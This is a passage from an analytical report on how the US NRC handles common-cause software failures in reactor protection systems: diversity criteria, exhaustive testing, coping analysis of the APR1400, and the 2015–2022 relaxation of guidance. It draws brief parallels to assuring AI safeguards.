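4. For each event in the plant's accident analysis, check whether enough protective equipment still starts.
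5. Repeat with the next set of identical blocks.

An applicant usually has to consider 20 or 30 events under deliberately harsh assumptions. For example, Preckshot assumes that self-checking software detects only the malfunctions its designers anticipated, and that the failure stays hidden until an accident reveals it.

One of his sample charts, for a pressurised-water reactor, shows that the effect of a failure depends on where it occurs. If one group of shutdown computers fails in every division, the reactor still shuts down because other equipment detects a high water level in a steam generator or a high neutron level in the core. But every automatic shutdown depends on a subsystem called global trip, so if that fails in every division, the operators have to shut down the reactor by hand. The chart comes from an analysis in progress, and Preckshot explains that designers later corrected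 many of the weaknesses in his examples or showed that they were not real.

The results depend heavily on which blocks the analyst treats as alike. In the sample analyses, Preckshot assumes that two computers have no common way of failing if they read different sensors and combine the readings with different logic, even if they use the same type of hardware and the same operating system. He excludes the operating system as a separate cause of failure because the vendor describes it as simple, and adds that this would not be valid for a complex one. These assumptions are reasonable, but the analysis does not test them. Knight and Leveson found that faults in seemingly unrelated parts of different programs could cause failures on the same input, so a reviewer has good reason to ask for evidence that the computers differ in the ways that matter.

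### Diversity inside the system

To rule out a failure by diversity, the applicant must show that different parts of the system would not share the defect. The NRC staff set five criteria:

- Each diverse part can perform every safety function without the others, and the differences between the parts are great enough to deal with unneeded operation too.
- The parts do not rely on common components and are not vulnerable to the same CCFs.
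- They share no resource, such as a power supply, memory or communications module, whose failure could defeat the safety function or leave the plant in a state that staff could not reasonably deal with. They also share no engineering or maintenance tool whose failure could affect all of them.
- Each part is reliable and available in the conditions in which the plant would need it.
- Periodic checks confirm that each part still works.

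Suppose a protection system has four divisions and needs two votes for a shutdown. If three divisions use design A and one uses design B, a defect in A can leave only one working vote, so the diversity does not help. With two divisions of each design, the B divisions can still shut down the reactor, unless one of them is out of service for maintenance when the defect strikes. The two A divisions could also both vote for a shutdown by mistake, which would shut down the reactor unnecessarily. An applicant would have to address both problems before claiming that the diversity was sufficient.

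The criterion on tools also covers equipment outside the protection system. Two computers may have different processors and programs, but if technicians calibrate both with the same faulty tool, both can end up with the same wrong limit. A diagram of the finished system would not show the shared tool.

The second criterion is close to circular because it requires parts that are not vulnerable to the same common-cause failures, which is what the applicant has to prove. Reviewers still have to decide how different the parts must be to meet it. The same difficulty arises with a separate backup.

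### Testing every possibility

The applicant can instead try to show by testing that no hidden defects remain. The tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every transition between operating modes. For analog inputs, they must cover the whole range, including readings too high or too low to be valid. In every case, the testers must compare all the outputs with answers they wrote down in advance.

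An applicant can leave an input out of testing only if it is unused and the system can force it into a safe state. The tested system must accurately represent the one the plant will install, and the test results must account for the system operating when it isn't needed.

A simple voting device can meet this standard. If it has four on/off inputs and no memory, there are 2⁴ = 16 input combinations. Under a two-out-of-four rule, 11 of them should cause a shutdown and 5 should not. An engineer can check all 16 by hand, but the number of cases rises very quickly for more complicated devices.

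| Device | Cases to test | Time at 1,000 cases per second |
|---|---|---|
| Four on/off inputs, no memory | 16 | less than a second |
| 32 on/off inputs, no memory | 4.3 billion | 50 days |
| Four on/off inputs, with an output that depends on the last ten steps | 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| Four sensor readings with 4,096 possible values each, no memory | 280 trillion | 8,900 years |

Memory complicates testing as much as extra inputs do. The third device has no more inputs than the first, but the tester has to try 16 possibilities at each of ten steps, or 16¹⁰ sequences in all. If the device could remember events indefinitely, the tester would also have to prove that testing sequences beyond a certain length would reveal nothing new.

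Testing every transition between normal operation and the self-test should have found the Turkey Point defect, which separate tests of each would have missed.

Even complete testing can miss errors in the system's requirements. Testers use those requirements to decide what the device should do, so if the requirements are wrong, the device can pass every test and still do the wrong thing in an accident.

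AI safeguards that process text cannot meet the testing criterion, because they have too many possible inputs to test. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible messages of even 20 lower-case letters. A developer can estimate a classifier's failure rate from a sample of messages, but the NRC staff do not accept testing a sample as grounds for ruling out a shared defect.

### Other measures and qualitative arguments

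Applicants may propose measures other than diversity or exhaustive testing. The NRC staff give the example of a watchdog timer that does not depend on the system's software. Typically, the software has to reset the timer at short intervals. If the software freezes, the timer runs out and puts the plant's equipment into a safe state.

For a measure that the NRC has not already approved, the applicant must name the vulnerabilities or causes of failure that the measure addresses. If these come from a hazard analysis, the applicant must also show that the analysis was sufficiently correct and complete. The applicant must then describe how the measure deals with those causes, including its conditions and limits, give a technical basis for expecting it to work, and explain how to demonstrate its effectiveness. If the NRC has already approved the measure, the reviewer mainly checks that the applicant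 is using it for its approved purpose and under the approved conditions.

This route is narrower than diversity. A different system might protect the plant from a defect that nobody has thought of, but here the applicant must name the causes of failure, and measures aimed at those causes give no assurance about the rest. A watchdog timer, for example, can catch a program that has stopped, but it may not catch one that keeps running and calculates the wrong temperature. Preckshot reported that these timers had proved difficult to implement reliably. In his worst case, the failed software keeps resetting the timer as if nothing were wrong.

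The qualitative assessment is the least demanding route. The applicant argues from design features that make a shared failure less likely, the quality of the development process, and experience with the equipment in use. Failure analyses must support the argument. One common type examines how each component could fail, and another works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The applicant must also show that the system will not cause a failure that undermines the assumptions behind the plant's licence.

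The applicant must show that a common-cause failure is much less likely than the other kinds of failure in the plant's safety report. This is a comparison, so the applicant does not need to calculate a failure rate for the software. Good operating experience can sometimes make up for uncertainty about the design or the development process.

NRC staff accept careful development and a good record as grounds for ruling out a shared defect only for systems in the middle and bottom ranks. For a reactor protection system, even the two together are not enough. An AI developer who relies on a careful process and an absence of known incidents makes much the same argument, and a regulator who followed the NRC would not accept it for a safeguard against the most serious harms.

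An applicant can use different methods for different parts of a system. For example, exhaustive testing might rule out a defect in a simple voting device, while diversity protects against defects in the computers that send it votes.

### What a diverse backup needs on paper

An applicant that cannot rule out a shared failure may rely on a diverse backup instead. The Commission requires a "documented basis" for believing that the same failure is unlikely to disable the backup. The backup may be equipment the plant already has, a new system, or an operator's action if there is enough time for it.

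Many plants already have equipment for an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS), in which a fairly ordinary disturbance calls for a shutdown but the control rods do not go in. In an example from the NRC staff, an applicant that relies on this equipment as a backup to a new protection system must show that it does not share the new system's vulnerability, that it is good enough to work in the conditions the accident would create, and that it responds to all the events the protection system does.

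An applicant that puts an existing system to a new use must review that system's history. The application must identify every feature that distinguishes the old system from the new one. Reviewers look especially for connections and shared resources that the applicant has overlooked, since these could expose both systems to one failure. The applicant must also check how the plant's licensing documents describe the old system, and revise them if the new use changes their assumptions.

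If a backup that is not safety-related is an ordinary control system that runs all the time, the staff do not require it to meet extra quality standards. If it is on standby, the applicant must demonstrate that it will work when the plant needs it. The staff do not explain the difference, but it is presumably because people soon notice when a system they use every day stops working.

The applicant must show that a new backup can keep the plant within the limits for each event, is diverse enough from the main system, and is of adequate quality. The backup often has to operate the same pumps and valves as the main system, so the two can send conflicting commands. The applicant must document which command takes priority, and safety functions must come first. Choosing the priority can be complicated because some components have more than one safe state. For example, a valve may need to open in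 one accident and close in another.

The main system and the backup share the device that selects between their commands, so a defect in it could make both fail, however different they are. Reviewers therefore have to trace both systems through to the equipment they operate.

### How much difference is enough?

Diversity inside a system and a separate backup both depend on a judgement that two things are different enough. Preckshot divided the differences into six kinds: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. In the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), a team led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory split equipment into two kinds and renamed some of the others, so that the list would also suit devices other than ordinary computers. The seven kinds contain 25 specific differences. The table shows which differences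 the NRC ranked most and least effective within each kind.

| Kind of diversity | Most effective difference | Least effective difference |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analog and digital | Different arrangement of components |
| Equipment manufacturer | Different manufacturers and fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one manufacturer's design |
| Logic processing equipment | Different processor architectures | Different data-flow architectures |
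| Function | Different physical mechanisms, such as inserting rods and adding boron | Different response times |
| Life cycle | Different design companies | Different testers, installers or certifiers |
| Signal | Different quantities, sensed by different physical effects | The same quantity, sensed by a second set of similar sensors |
| Logic | Different algorithms and program structure | Different ways of representing the logic, such as programming languages |

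Preckshot warns that some of these differences can be superficial. Two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under different labels. A company with no nuclear experience may well produce a different design, but it may also make basic mistakes that an experienced company would avoid. The kinds of difference also overlap, because a different processor architecture forces programmers to use different supporting software.

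Preckshot also suggests how to combine the kinds of diversity. An analog system easily counts as diverse from a digital one. Two digital systems on different equipment from different manufacturers count if they also differ in their software, or in both their functions and their signals. If the same developer builds both on similar equipment, they probably need different software and either different functions or different signals. The applicant should document why its chosen combination is sufficient. He insists that diversity is no substitute for separation. If two systems depend on each other, the analyst assumes that they fail together, however different they are.

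Plant owners found this advice hard to apply. According to the NRC, owners typically concluded from their analyses that human diversity, meaning different people or organisations, was the only kind they could use without much doubt that the regulator would accept it. Unfortunately, Preckshot had called human diversity the most difficult kind to assess. The Oak Ridge team set out to answer the question "how much diversity is enough?"

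"Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems" defines three strategies based on practice in aerospace, aviation, chemical plants, railways and nuclear plants abroad. Strategy A combines fundamentally different technologies, such as analog and digital. Strategy B combines different approaches within one technology, such as an ordinary microprocessor and a programmable chip whose logic is in its circuits. Strategy C combines different versions of one approach, such as two makes of microprocessor. All three also include different functions, signals and design companies, among other differences.

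An appendix turns the list of differences into a score. Each difference receives a weight according to its rank among others of its kind. If there are n differences of that kind, the one ranked r has the weight

w = (n − r + 1) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

so four differences have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each kind of diversity also has a weight, W, which depends on how often 15 existing designs and official positions used it. Life-cycle differences, for example, appeared 41 times out of a possible 60, which gives a weight of 0.68. The score is

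S = Σ W × (sum of w for the differences present)

where Σ means adding the results for all seven kinds. A different design company contributes 0.68 × 0.4 = 0.27. The 15 examples had an average score of 2.71, and the team made this average the pass mark. They divided every score by it, so a design passes if the result is at least 1.

The NRC staff warn that this method "has not been benchmarked" and cannot be used on its own. They do not explain why, but the way the team built the score suggests several reasons.

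The most important limitation is that the team did not compare scores with failures. They tested the method on a typical Westinghouse ATWS system, which they called a benchmark, and on a proposed backup for a digital protection system. The first scored 1.07 and the second 1.24. The team took these results as support for the method because the scores agreed with the NRC's own judgements, but this agreement shows only that the method can reproduce what reviewers already believed. Testing whether a higher score means fewer joint failures would require data on joint failures in systems with different scores.

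The weights also rest on the assumption that when engineers use a kind of diversity often, they do so because it works, but they may use it because it is cheap or customary. The team left out six spacecraft and aircraft designs because these relied on mature development processes instead of diversity, so the average describes only organisations that had already chosen diversity. The average is also an odd pass mark, because unless all the examples have the same score, some of the designs that supposedly represent good practice must fail.

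Some of the worksheet's scores are hard to defend. A different programming language earns 0.07, nearly as much as the 0.10 for fundamentally different equipment from another manufacturer, although such equipment would usually earn points under other headings too. This is hard to reconcile with the National Research Council's advice not to rely on different languages. The worksheet also credits some differences automatically when a designer chooses others. These automatic credits make up more than half of the total for the proposed backup that scored 1.24. The team tells designers to check that the credited differences exist, but a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the designers did so.

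Adding up differences also ignores whether the two systems tend to fail on different inputs, which is what matters in Littlewood and Miller's model. One difference may be enough to protect against a particular defect, while five others may be irrelevant to it. The NRC team recognised part of this problem and advised users to choose differences that address the particular CCFs they are worried about, and to justify each one they count.

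## What if the protection software fails anyway?

An applicant who cannot rule out a shared software failure can assume it happens and calculate how the plant would respond, which engineers call a coping analysis. The analysis doesn't require knowing how likely the software defect is. If the radiation release and the damage to the plant stay within set limits, the regulator can accept the system even though its software may contain a serious defect. The same approach could also be useful for AI safeguards.

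### The steps and the limits

The analyst takes each event in the accident chapter of the plant's safety report and works through these steps:

1. Assume that the protection software has already failed when the event begins.
2. Identify what the failure disables and what still works.
3. Calculate how the plant responds.
4. Compare the result with the limits for that kind of event.

The calculation may use realistic assumptions, which the Commission has allowed since 1993. The applicant can assume that the plant starts at its normal power, temperature, pressure and flow, and that any equipment unaffected by the software failure is available. The applicant also considers one event at a time, so an analysis of a loss of grid power, for example, doesn't have to include a broken pipe. Applicants may use pessimistic assumptions instead if their plant can meet the limits that way.

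The NRC staff set different limits for expected disturbances and postulated accidents. Expected disturbances, such as a turbine shutting down, will probably happen at least once in a plant's life. Designers must also provide for postulated accidents, such as the rupture of a large pipe, even though a plant will probably never have one.

| | Expected disturbance | Postulated accident |
|---|---|---|
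| Radiation release | No more than 10% of the dose guideline | No more than the full dose guideline |
| Primary coolant boundary (the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's water) | Intact | Intact |
| Containment building | No separate limit | Intact |

The NRC's rules on siting reactors set the dose guideline at 250 millisieverts for a person who spends two hours at the edge of the zone the plant's owner controls. The limit for an expected disturbance is therefore 25 millisieverts.

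The limits do not prohibit damage to the fuel. The staff proposed in 1993 that the core must stay coolable, but the current guidance does not make this a separate limit. A core that lost its shape would probably cause the plant to exceed the other limits, though. When the accident is itself a broken pipe, the limit on the coolant boundary can only mean that the rest of the boundary must hold.

### A Korean reactor without its protection system

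*CCF Coping Analysis for the APR1400* (KEPCO and KHNP, 2013) applies these steps to a reactor that the two Korean power companies wanted the NRC to certify. The NRC later approved the design in *Advanced Power Reactor 1400 (APR1400) Design Certification*. The numbers here come from an early version of the analysis, which the companies were still revising in 2018 (KHNP, *Submittal of Revised Technical Report on CCF Coping Analysis*). The public text omits many of the calculated values as proprietary, so outsiders often cannot see how close a result came to its limit.

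The APR1400 is a pressurised-water reactor. Pumps circulate water through the core at high pressure and then through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, into steam that drives the turbine.

KEPCO and KHNP assume that one defect disables every safety function on the plant's standard safety computers. The reactor does not shut down automatically, and emergency cooling does not start. The computers send no signal to seal the containment or start its sprays, and none to the steam lines or backup feedwater pumps. The control room cannot send commands through the failed computers to the emergency diesel generators. One set of displays also fails because it runs on the same type of computer, although it is not officially classed as safety equipment. An analyst who relied on the official classes would have missed it.

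The plant still has a diverse protection system that uses different hardware and software. This system shuts down the reactor if pressure in the coolant or containment gets too high, and can start the backup feedwater and emergency cooling. The ordinary control systems run on another type of computer, so they keep working. Operators also have some hardwired switches and displays.

The companies first assessed more than 30 events using engineering judgement and hand calculations. For example, they estimated that a fault that cooled the feedwater would raise the reactor's power by less than the margin the plant always keeps in reserve, so they did not simulate it. They chose eight other events for computer simulation.

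One was a fault that sends too much feedwater to the steam generators. The extra water cools the reactor's own water, which makes the core produce more power. The danger is that a film of steam will form on the fuel, insulating it and making it overheat. Engineers measure the margin by dividing the heat flow that would produce such a film by the actual heat flow. For this reactor, the ratio must not fall below 1.29. In the simulation, it fell to 2.23 after 125 seconds and then slowly recovered. No fuel failed, although the reactor kept running until the operators shut it down at 30 minutes.

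A large pipe break is much more dangerous. Water pours out of the reactor and the pressure collapses. Tanks of water empty into the reactor without needing a signal and keep the core cool for a short time. Once they run out, the water level falls below the top of the fuel, and the core can suffer damage within five minutes. The companies assume operators take no action in the first 30 minutes, so they could not rely on manual switches. Instead, they gave the diverse protection system an automatic emergency cooling signal, triggered by low coolant pressure. With this signal, all four pumps start, the water level recovers, and the metal tubes around the fuel stay within their limit of 1,204°C (2,200°F).

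If a steam pipe breaks inside the containment, the main worry is that pressure will damage the building. The diverse protection system shuts down the reactor after 3.15 seconds. The pressure in the building peaks at 262 seconds and falls slightly, but starts to rise again at 1,290 seconds. At 1,800 seconds (30 minutes), the operators start two sprays and close the valve on the damaged steam generator. The peak stays below the limit of 123.7 pounds per square inch, about eight times the starting pressure. But by the time the operators act, the pressure has been rising for eight and a half minutes, so the result depends on them acting on time.

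The table gives four more of the simulated events. None of them causes fuel failures.

| Event | What keeps the fuel safe | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| All four coolant pumps lose power | The same loss of power releases the control rods, which fall into the core | Breakers open at 5.55 seconds; the margin is smallest at 7.23 seconds |
| One coolant pump seizes | Changes in fuel and water temperature steady the reactor's power | The margin is smallest at 178.6 seconds; operators shut down the reactor at 30 minutes |
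| A control rod shoots out of the core | Rising temperatures bring the power back down | Power peaks within 1 second and returns to normal within 100; operators shut down the reactor at 30 minutes |
| A steam generator tube breaks | The control systems slow the loss of pressure until operators shut down the reactor and isolate the leak | Operators begin at 30 minutes |

In the first of these events, the diverse protection system also sends a shutdown signal, but a tenth of a second after the breakers have opened.

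The eighth simulation, of a steam pipe breaking outside the containment, has a worse outcome. The reactor keeps running until the steam generators run low on water, which makes the coolant pressure jump and triggers the diverse shutdown. The companies calculate that some of the fuel may fail. The plant still passes, because the core remains coolable, the radiation doses stay within the guideline and the coolant pressure stays below its limit.

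### When an operator's action counts

In several of these simulations, the reactor runs until somebody shuts it down by hand. The NRC staff allow an applicant to count an operator's action as a backup if it meets these conditions:

- There is enough time for the action to be effective.
- A human-factors evaluation, which examines how people perform with the plant's equipment and procedures, has shown that the action is both feasible and reliable.
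- The controls and displays are unlikely to fail from the same cause as the protection system.
- The operators can reach the equipment during the accident, and it will work in the conditions the accident creates.

Operators need time to notice the problem, work out what it is, find the right procedure and carry it out, and the equipment then needs time to take effect. In a large pipe break at an APR1400 reactor, all of this would have to happen within about five minutes.

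The 30-minute delay in the Korean analysis comes from a cautious reading of an industry standard. KEPCO and KHNP consider it conservative because alarms would alert the operators much sooner. It is conservative about when the operators start, but the calculation also assumes that by then they know what is wrong and respond correctly. In *A CCF Diagnostic Method for APR1400*, 조 (Cho), an instrumentation engineer at a Korean reactor design company, proposes a separate system to detect a shared failure of the safety computers and sound an alarm. 조 reports that operators sometimes struggled to act in time when the APR1400's human-factors tests simulated accidents. Applicants therefore need to test whether crews can meet the deadline, even when it looks generous.

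A manual switch is useless if its signal has to pass through the failed software. The NRC staff therefore expect the switch to connect downstream of any equipment that the failure could affect. In the APR1400, wires run from the emergency switches to modules that contain no software and send commands directly to the pumps and valves. Each module also receives commands from the main and diverse protection systems. If the commands from those two systems conflict, the module puts the pump or valve in the state the designers chose as safe. A command from the emergency switch overrides both systems.

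The designers kept the switches simple, so an operator can use them to start emergency equipment but not to return it to its earlier state. Somebody has to use controls in an equipment room to do that, and to operate some valves that release steam or lower the coolant pressure. An NRC reviewer would need to know whether people could get into that room during the accident.

Operators also need trustworthy readings. The APR1400 has a separate set of displays that receive the sensor signals before they reach the safety computers, so a defect in those computers does not affect the displays.

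### Controls that a plant needs in any case

The Commission's fourth point requires independent displays and manual controls in the main control room even if automatic backups can handle every event in the coping analysis. These displays and controls must cover the critical safety functions, which in an ordinary water-cooled reactor are controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough water in the reactor, sealing the containment and keeping it intact.

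Each manual control must operate a whole system or division, so that an operator can start emergency cooling with one action instead of opening valves one by one. The applicant must list the minimum set of displays and controls, show that the manual actions are feasible and reliable, and provide procedures and training. If the plant's licence allows one division to be out of service continuously, the controls must work on at least one division that is in service.

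The current guidance does not require these controls to be hardwired or safety-grade, although people have argued over this since the policy began. Some plants must still meet older standards that require certain manual controls to match the quality of the protection system. Since 2023, applicants have also been able to propose a different arrangement if it makes the plant just as safe.

The same switches can often count both as the backup for a particular accident and as the controls that the fourth point requires. The separate requirement is still useful because a coping analysis covers only the events on its list, and operators with working displays and switches have some chance of dealing with an accident that nobody listed.

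### When the software acts by mistake

A software defect can also make equipment operate when it isn't needed, which engineers call spurious operation. For example, a false signal could close the valves on all the APR1400's main steam lines while the reactor is at full power. This would cut off steam to the turbine and the main feedwater pumps.

The NRC staff treat a spurious operation as the start of an event, so the applicant does not have to combine it with a separate accident. If the applicant has neither ruled it out nor fully dealt with it by other means, its consequences must stay within the limits in the plant's safety report or licence application. Operators usually notice a spurious operation quickly, because instruments on the equipment show that it has moved. However, the defect behind it may stay hidden for years if only a particular combination of signals triggers it.

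The staff warn that a partial response can be worse than none. Suppose a reactor needs emergency cooling but only one division starts, while the display shows the whole system working. The operators have reason to think the core is getting enough water and may turn to other problems. If nothing had started and the display had shown that, they would probably have used the manual switches at once. Reviewers therefore have to consider both partial operation and total failure, each combined with false readings.

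A complete loss of the safety computers is not the worst case if a partial response could mislead the operators. This is a problem for the APR1400 analysis, in which KEPCO and KHNP call complete loss a "bounding approach", meaning that no other failure of those computers would be worse. They also assume that the failed software leaves valves in their existing positions. The separate displays would help by showing the true water level, but the operators would still have to decide which display to believe. The alarm that 조 proposes might help with that decision.

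The companies did consider some spurious operations, including emergency cooling that starts by mistake, and concluded that the plant would remain safe. Their separate report, *Control System CCF Analysis* (KEPCO and KHNP, 2014), covers shared failures of the ordinary control systems.

Applicants have less guidance on spurious operation than on a protection system that fails to act. Burzynski (2020) made this objection to a draft of the NRC's guidance in *Treatment of Spurious Actuations in Branch Technical Position 7-19*. He pointed out that the Commission's first three points do not explicitly mention a shared failure that makes several pieces of equipment operate at once. He argued that the engineering standard cited in the draft covered ordinary control equipment only if it was connected to safety equipment or close to it. He also noted that the NRC had no method for analysing these hazards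 comparable to the one Preckshot wrote for failures to act.

The staff partly meet the second objection in Revision 9 by telling reviewers to concentrate on ordinary equipment connected to safety equipment. They also state that spurious operations caused by shared software defects are beyond the design basis, so applicants may analyse them with realistic assumptions. But the guidance still has no step-by-step method for finding these spurious operations, which is a serious gap because software can take a wrong action in far more ways than it can fail to act.

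### How far to trust the result

A coping analysis removes the need to estimate how likely the software defect is, but its result still depends on the backup being independent. The APR1400 survives a large pipe break only if the defect in the safety computers leaves the diverse protection system unharmed. KEPCO and KHNP assume this in the coping analysis and argue for it in other reports. If they are wrong, the core could be damaged within five minutes, whatever the simulation predicts. A regulator therefore has to examine the evidence for the backup's independence as carefully as the calculation.

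Realistic assumptions can also make a large difference. If control rods withdraw by accident, pressure rises until the diverse protection system shuts the reactor down. The ordinary safety analysis assumes an unusually low starting pressure to delay the shutdown. The coping analysis starts from the normal 2,250 pounds per square inch, so the shutdown comes much earlier. Partly for this reason, the companies decided they did not need to simulate the event.

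They also assume that grid power stays on unless its loss is the event being studied. In a large pipe break, the emergency cooling pumps need electricity, but the software failure has cut off the normal commands to the emergency diesel generators. The plant also has gas turbine generators, but the simulation does not test whether they would start in time. The ordinary analysis of a seized coolant pump is stricter because it assumes that grid power fails when the reactor shuts down.

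The companies leave out fires, floods and earthquakes. An earthquake could break a pipe, cut off the grid and damage ordinary control equipment, which the coping analysis treats as separate problems. A plant in its normal state with everything else working is the easiest case to calculate, but it may not be the one in which the software is most likely to fail, because unusual conditions can trigger hidden software defects.

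Other assumptions are harsh. A real defect might disable only some of the safety computers, and trained operators would probably respond to an alarm well within 30 minutes. It is hard to tell whether the harsh assumptions outweigh the generous ones, but a regulator could get a better idea by asking the applicant to repeat the most important calculations with the grid unavailable or the operators ten minutes late.

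Another weakness is that the list of events comes from the plant's accident analysis, and a defect that operates several systems at once could create a situation that is not on it. The assessment can also still depend on judgements about probability. KEPCO and KHNP say that a single control rod could withdraw by accident only if several wiring faults coincided with several serious operator errors, and the operators then repeatedly ignored the warning signs. They consider this so unlikely that slight fuel damage would be acceptable. That may be reasonable, but the main attraction of this kind of analysis is that it avoids such judgements about the software.

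Large pipe breaks raise the same issue. Big pipes in reactors usually leak before they break, so an applicant can argue that operators would detect the leak and shut down the plant in time. According to KEPCO and KHNP, the NRC had in the past accepted a plant's vulnerability to a large break combined with a software failure, but by 2013 it no longer let applicants use this argument to avoid analysing that combination. Revision 9 nevertheless gives leak detection as an example of how an applicant might justify leaving a known vulnerability uncorrected. The NRC staff would judge each case separately, based on the pipes' design, how cracks grow in them, how well the plant detects leaks, and what the operators would do.

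The argument has some merit, because engineers can test how cracks grow in steel, whereas they have no comparable way to predict software defects. But it fails if a pipe breaks without leaking first, or if the leak readings depend on the defective computers. In the APR1400, the diverse protection system sends a cooling signal automatically, without anyone having to notice a leak.

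## How was the nuclear guidance relaxed, and who disagreed?

A plant that cannot cope with a shared software failure needs a backup, which costs money and needs its own review. It would often be cheaper to argue that the failure is too unlikely to matter. Between 2015 and 2024, the NRC staff accepted this argument for less important equipment but continued to resist it for reactor protection systems. They also gave applicants a new way to use probabilities for the most important systems, with an exception that may be significant.

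Much of the pressure for change came from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the companies that design, run and supply American reactors.

### A rule that the Commission turned down

The NRC staff's August 2015 draft of Revision 7 of *Branch Technical Position 7-19* explained that nobody can generally prove a digital system free of errors. Reviewers therefore had to treat redundant divisions with identical software as susceptible to a shared failure.

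This was guidance, which applicants may depart from if they can justify an alternative. Some staff members wanted to put a diversity requirement into the regulations, which are harder to avoid. They had an opportunity because the NRC was updating its rules on IEEE 603, a standard for reactor safety systems. The NRC had made the 1991 edition legally binding. Satorius (2015), then the head of the NRC staff, asked the Commission in *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2009* to publish a proposed rule adopting the 2009 edition.

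By then, the staff had already removed the diversity requirement from the proposal because of an internal disagreement. One formal objection was that complex systems could have shared failures that the draft rule did not address and diversity might not prevent, and that the whole rule needed a different approach. The staff kept their approach but removed the diversity requirement and planned a separate rule on diversity. This led to another objection, recorded in NRC's *Basis for NCP-2015-001*, that the removal "leaves a regulatory gap". Two more objections concerned limits on data communication. Thirteen staff members formally declined to concur with the proposal, including Samir Darbali, who later led the staff's presentation of the more flexible policy.

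The economic case was also weak. Satorius acknowledged that the benefits the staff had quantified did not cover the costs. The staff relied on other benefits, such as more predictable reviews and faster replacement of old analog equipment.

The Commission rejected the proposal on 25 February 2016, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2015 Commission Papers*. The staff had removed the diversity requirement before the proposal reached the commissioners, so the commissioners did not reject that requirement. But the 2009 edition included a clause on common-cause failures that the 1991 edition lacks, so rejecting the proposal left the NRC's detailed criteria in policy and guidance.

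### Concessions for less important equipment

In 2018, the staff told the Commission that the 1993 policy was still appropriate, but that the effort an applicant put into an assessment should depend on the system's importance to safety, and that some minor systems might not need a full assessment. The same year, the staff clarified how plant owners could use a qualitative assessment to judge how likely a digital system was to fail, including when deciding whether a change needed the NRC's permission. Eric Benner, who headed the responsible engineering division, later said that the staff had not changed the policy in 2018 because they did not think it was an impediment.

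Revision 8 of the guidance, issued in January 2021, applied the same idea to licence reviews. An applicant could now rule out a shared failure in a less important system by arguing that the failure was unlikely enough.

NEI supported the graded approach but wanted other changes. Writing for NEI, Geier (2020) argued in *Industry Comments on Draft Revision 8 to Branch Technical Position (BTP) 7-19* that the section on spurious operation lacked a proper regulatory basis and clear criteria for reviewers. The staff's example was an emergency cooling system in which one division starts while the displays give false readings. NEI pointed out that this was inconsistent with Preckshot's method, which assumes that identical blocks fail in every division and all other blocks respond correctly. NEI was right about the method, but real software can still fail in a way the method leaves out. The staff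 kept spurious operation in the guidance.

The NRC staff also had to decide which defects to cover. According to NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Controls* (2020), a transcript of a meeting with the committee's specialists, some commenters wanted the guidance to cover only software, and others wanted it to cover hardware too. The staff included both, but adopted NEI's suggestion to refer to "latent design defects", which excludes manufacturing faults.

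The NRC and NEI also disagreed about measures other than diversity. The draft allowed applicants to rely on measures that the NRC had already approved. NEI wanted the NRC to approve a method with a set of design objectives, which each applicant could meet in its own way, and did not want to submit a list of measures for approval. Revision 9 has since given applicants some of this freedom by letting them justify measures that the NRC has not already approved.

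### The case for relaxing the policy

The best argument for a more flexible policy is that strict rules can make plants less safe. Much of the analog equipment in older plants is wearing out, and the NRC staff agree that modern digital equipment is more reliable. If every replacement needs a costly backup and a long review, owners have a reason to keep the old equipment longer. Some staff members who objected to the 2015 proposal worried that it would make upgrades harder.

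A backup also adds complexity. It needs its own maintenance, it can start equipment by mistake, and its commands can conflict with those of the main system. At a May 2022 meeting, recorded in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital I&C Subcommittee* (2022), Benner said diversity was still important but not always the right choice, because of the complexity it adds.

Development methods have also improved. Darbali told the same meeting that design practices and quality assurance had advanced in many ways since the policy was written almost 30 years earlier, but that shared failures were still a concern. Supporters of a more flexible policy can also point out that no reactor accident is known to have resulted from a shared software failure. At Turkey Point, a defect did stop several redundant controllers from responding, but only during a test.

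If shared failures are rare and dangerous only during an accident, which is also rare, an owner might prevent more harm by spending the money on something else. This argument is reasonable unless the accident itself triggers the defect, which is a real possibility.

### How much a good record can prove

A record without failures is evidence of reliability, and we can calculate how strong it is. If a system has responded correctly to n demands, and these were independent and typical of the demands that matter, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at that confidence therefore requires about 3,000 demands without a failure.

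Protection systems rarely have to act. If each plant had one real demand a year, a hundred plants with identical software would need 30 years to accumulate 3,000 demands. But plants use different software and change it over time. Most of their demands also come from ordinary disturbances, such as a turbine shutting down, which provide little evidence of how the software would behave after a large pipe break.

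Engineers can draw on experience with similar systems and add simulated accidents to the record. This evidence might justify a claim that a shared failure happens on fewer than 1 in 10 demands, or perhaps 1 in 100, but it is very unlikely to justify a claim of 1 in a million.

### The staff's answer in 2022

In August 2022, the staff asked the Commission to expand its policy so that applicants could use a risk-informed approach for even the most important systems (Dorman 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, usually called SECY-22-0076). This approach combines estimates of accident frequency with other factors, such as safety margins, and could allow a plant to do without an automatic backup.

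The paper did not allow applicants to claim that their software was too reliable to fail. Dorman, then head of the NRC staff, wrote that experience was "insufficient to establish confidence in quantifying the probability" of shared digital failures. The staff therefore could not approve a numerical argument that good design had made such a failure less likely in one of the most important systems. Existing risk models also lacked the detail about digital equipment needed to compare the benefits of different design techniques. If experience ever provided enough confidence, the staff would inform the Commission before approving such an argument.

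They proposed that applicants assume the failure happens and calculate how much risk it adds. The calculation uses a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to cause an accident. Revision 9 explains how to do it:

1. Calculate the plant's risk with the shared failure given a probability of 0.
2. Give the shared failure a probability of 1, and include its effects on equipment and on the operators.
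3. Calculate the risk again and find the increase.

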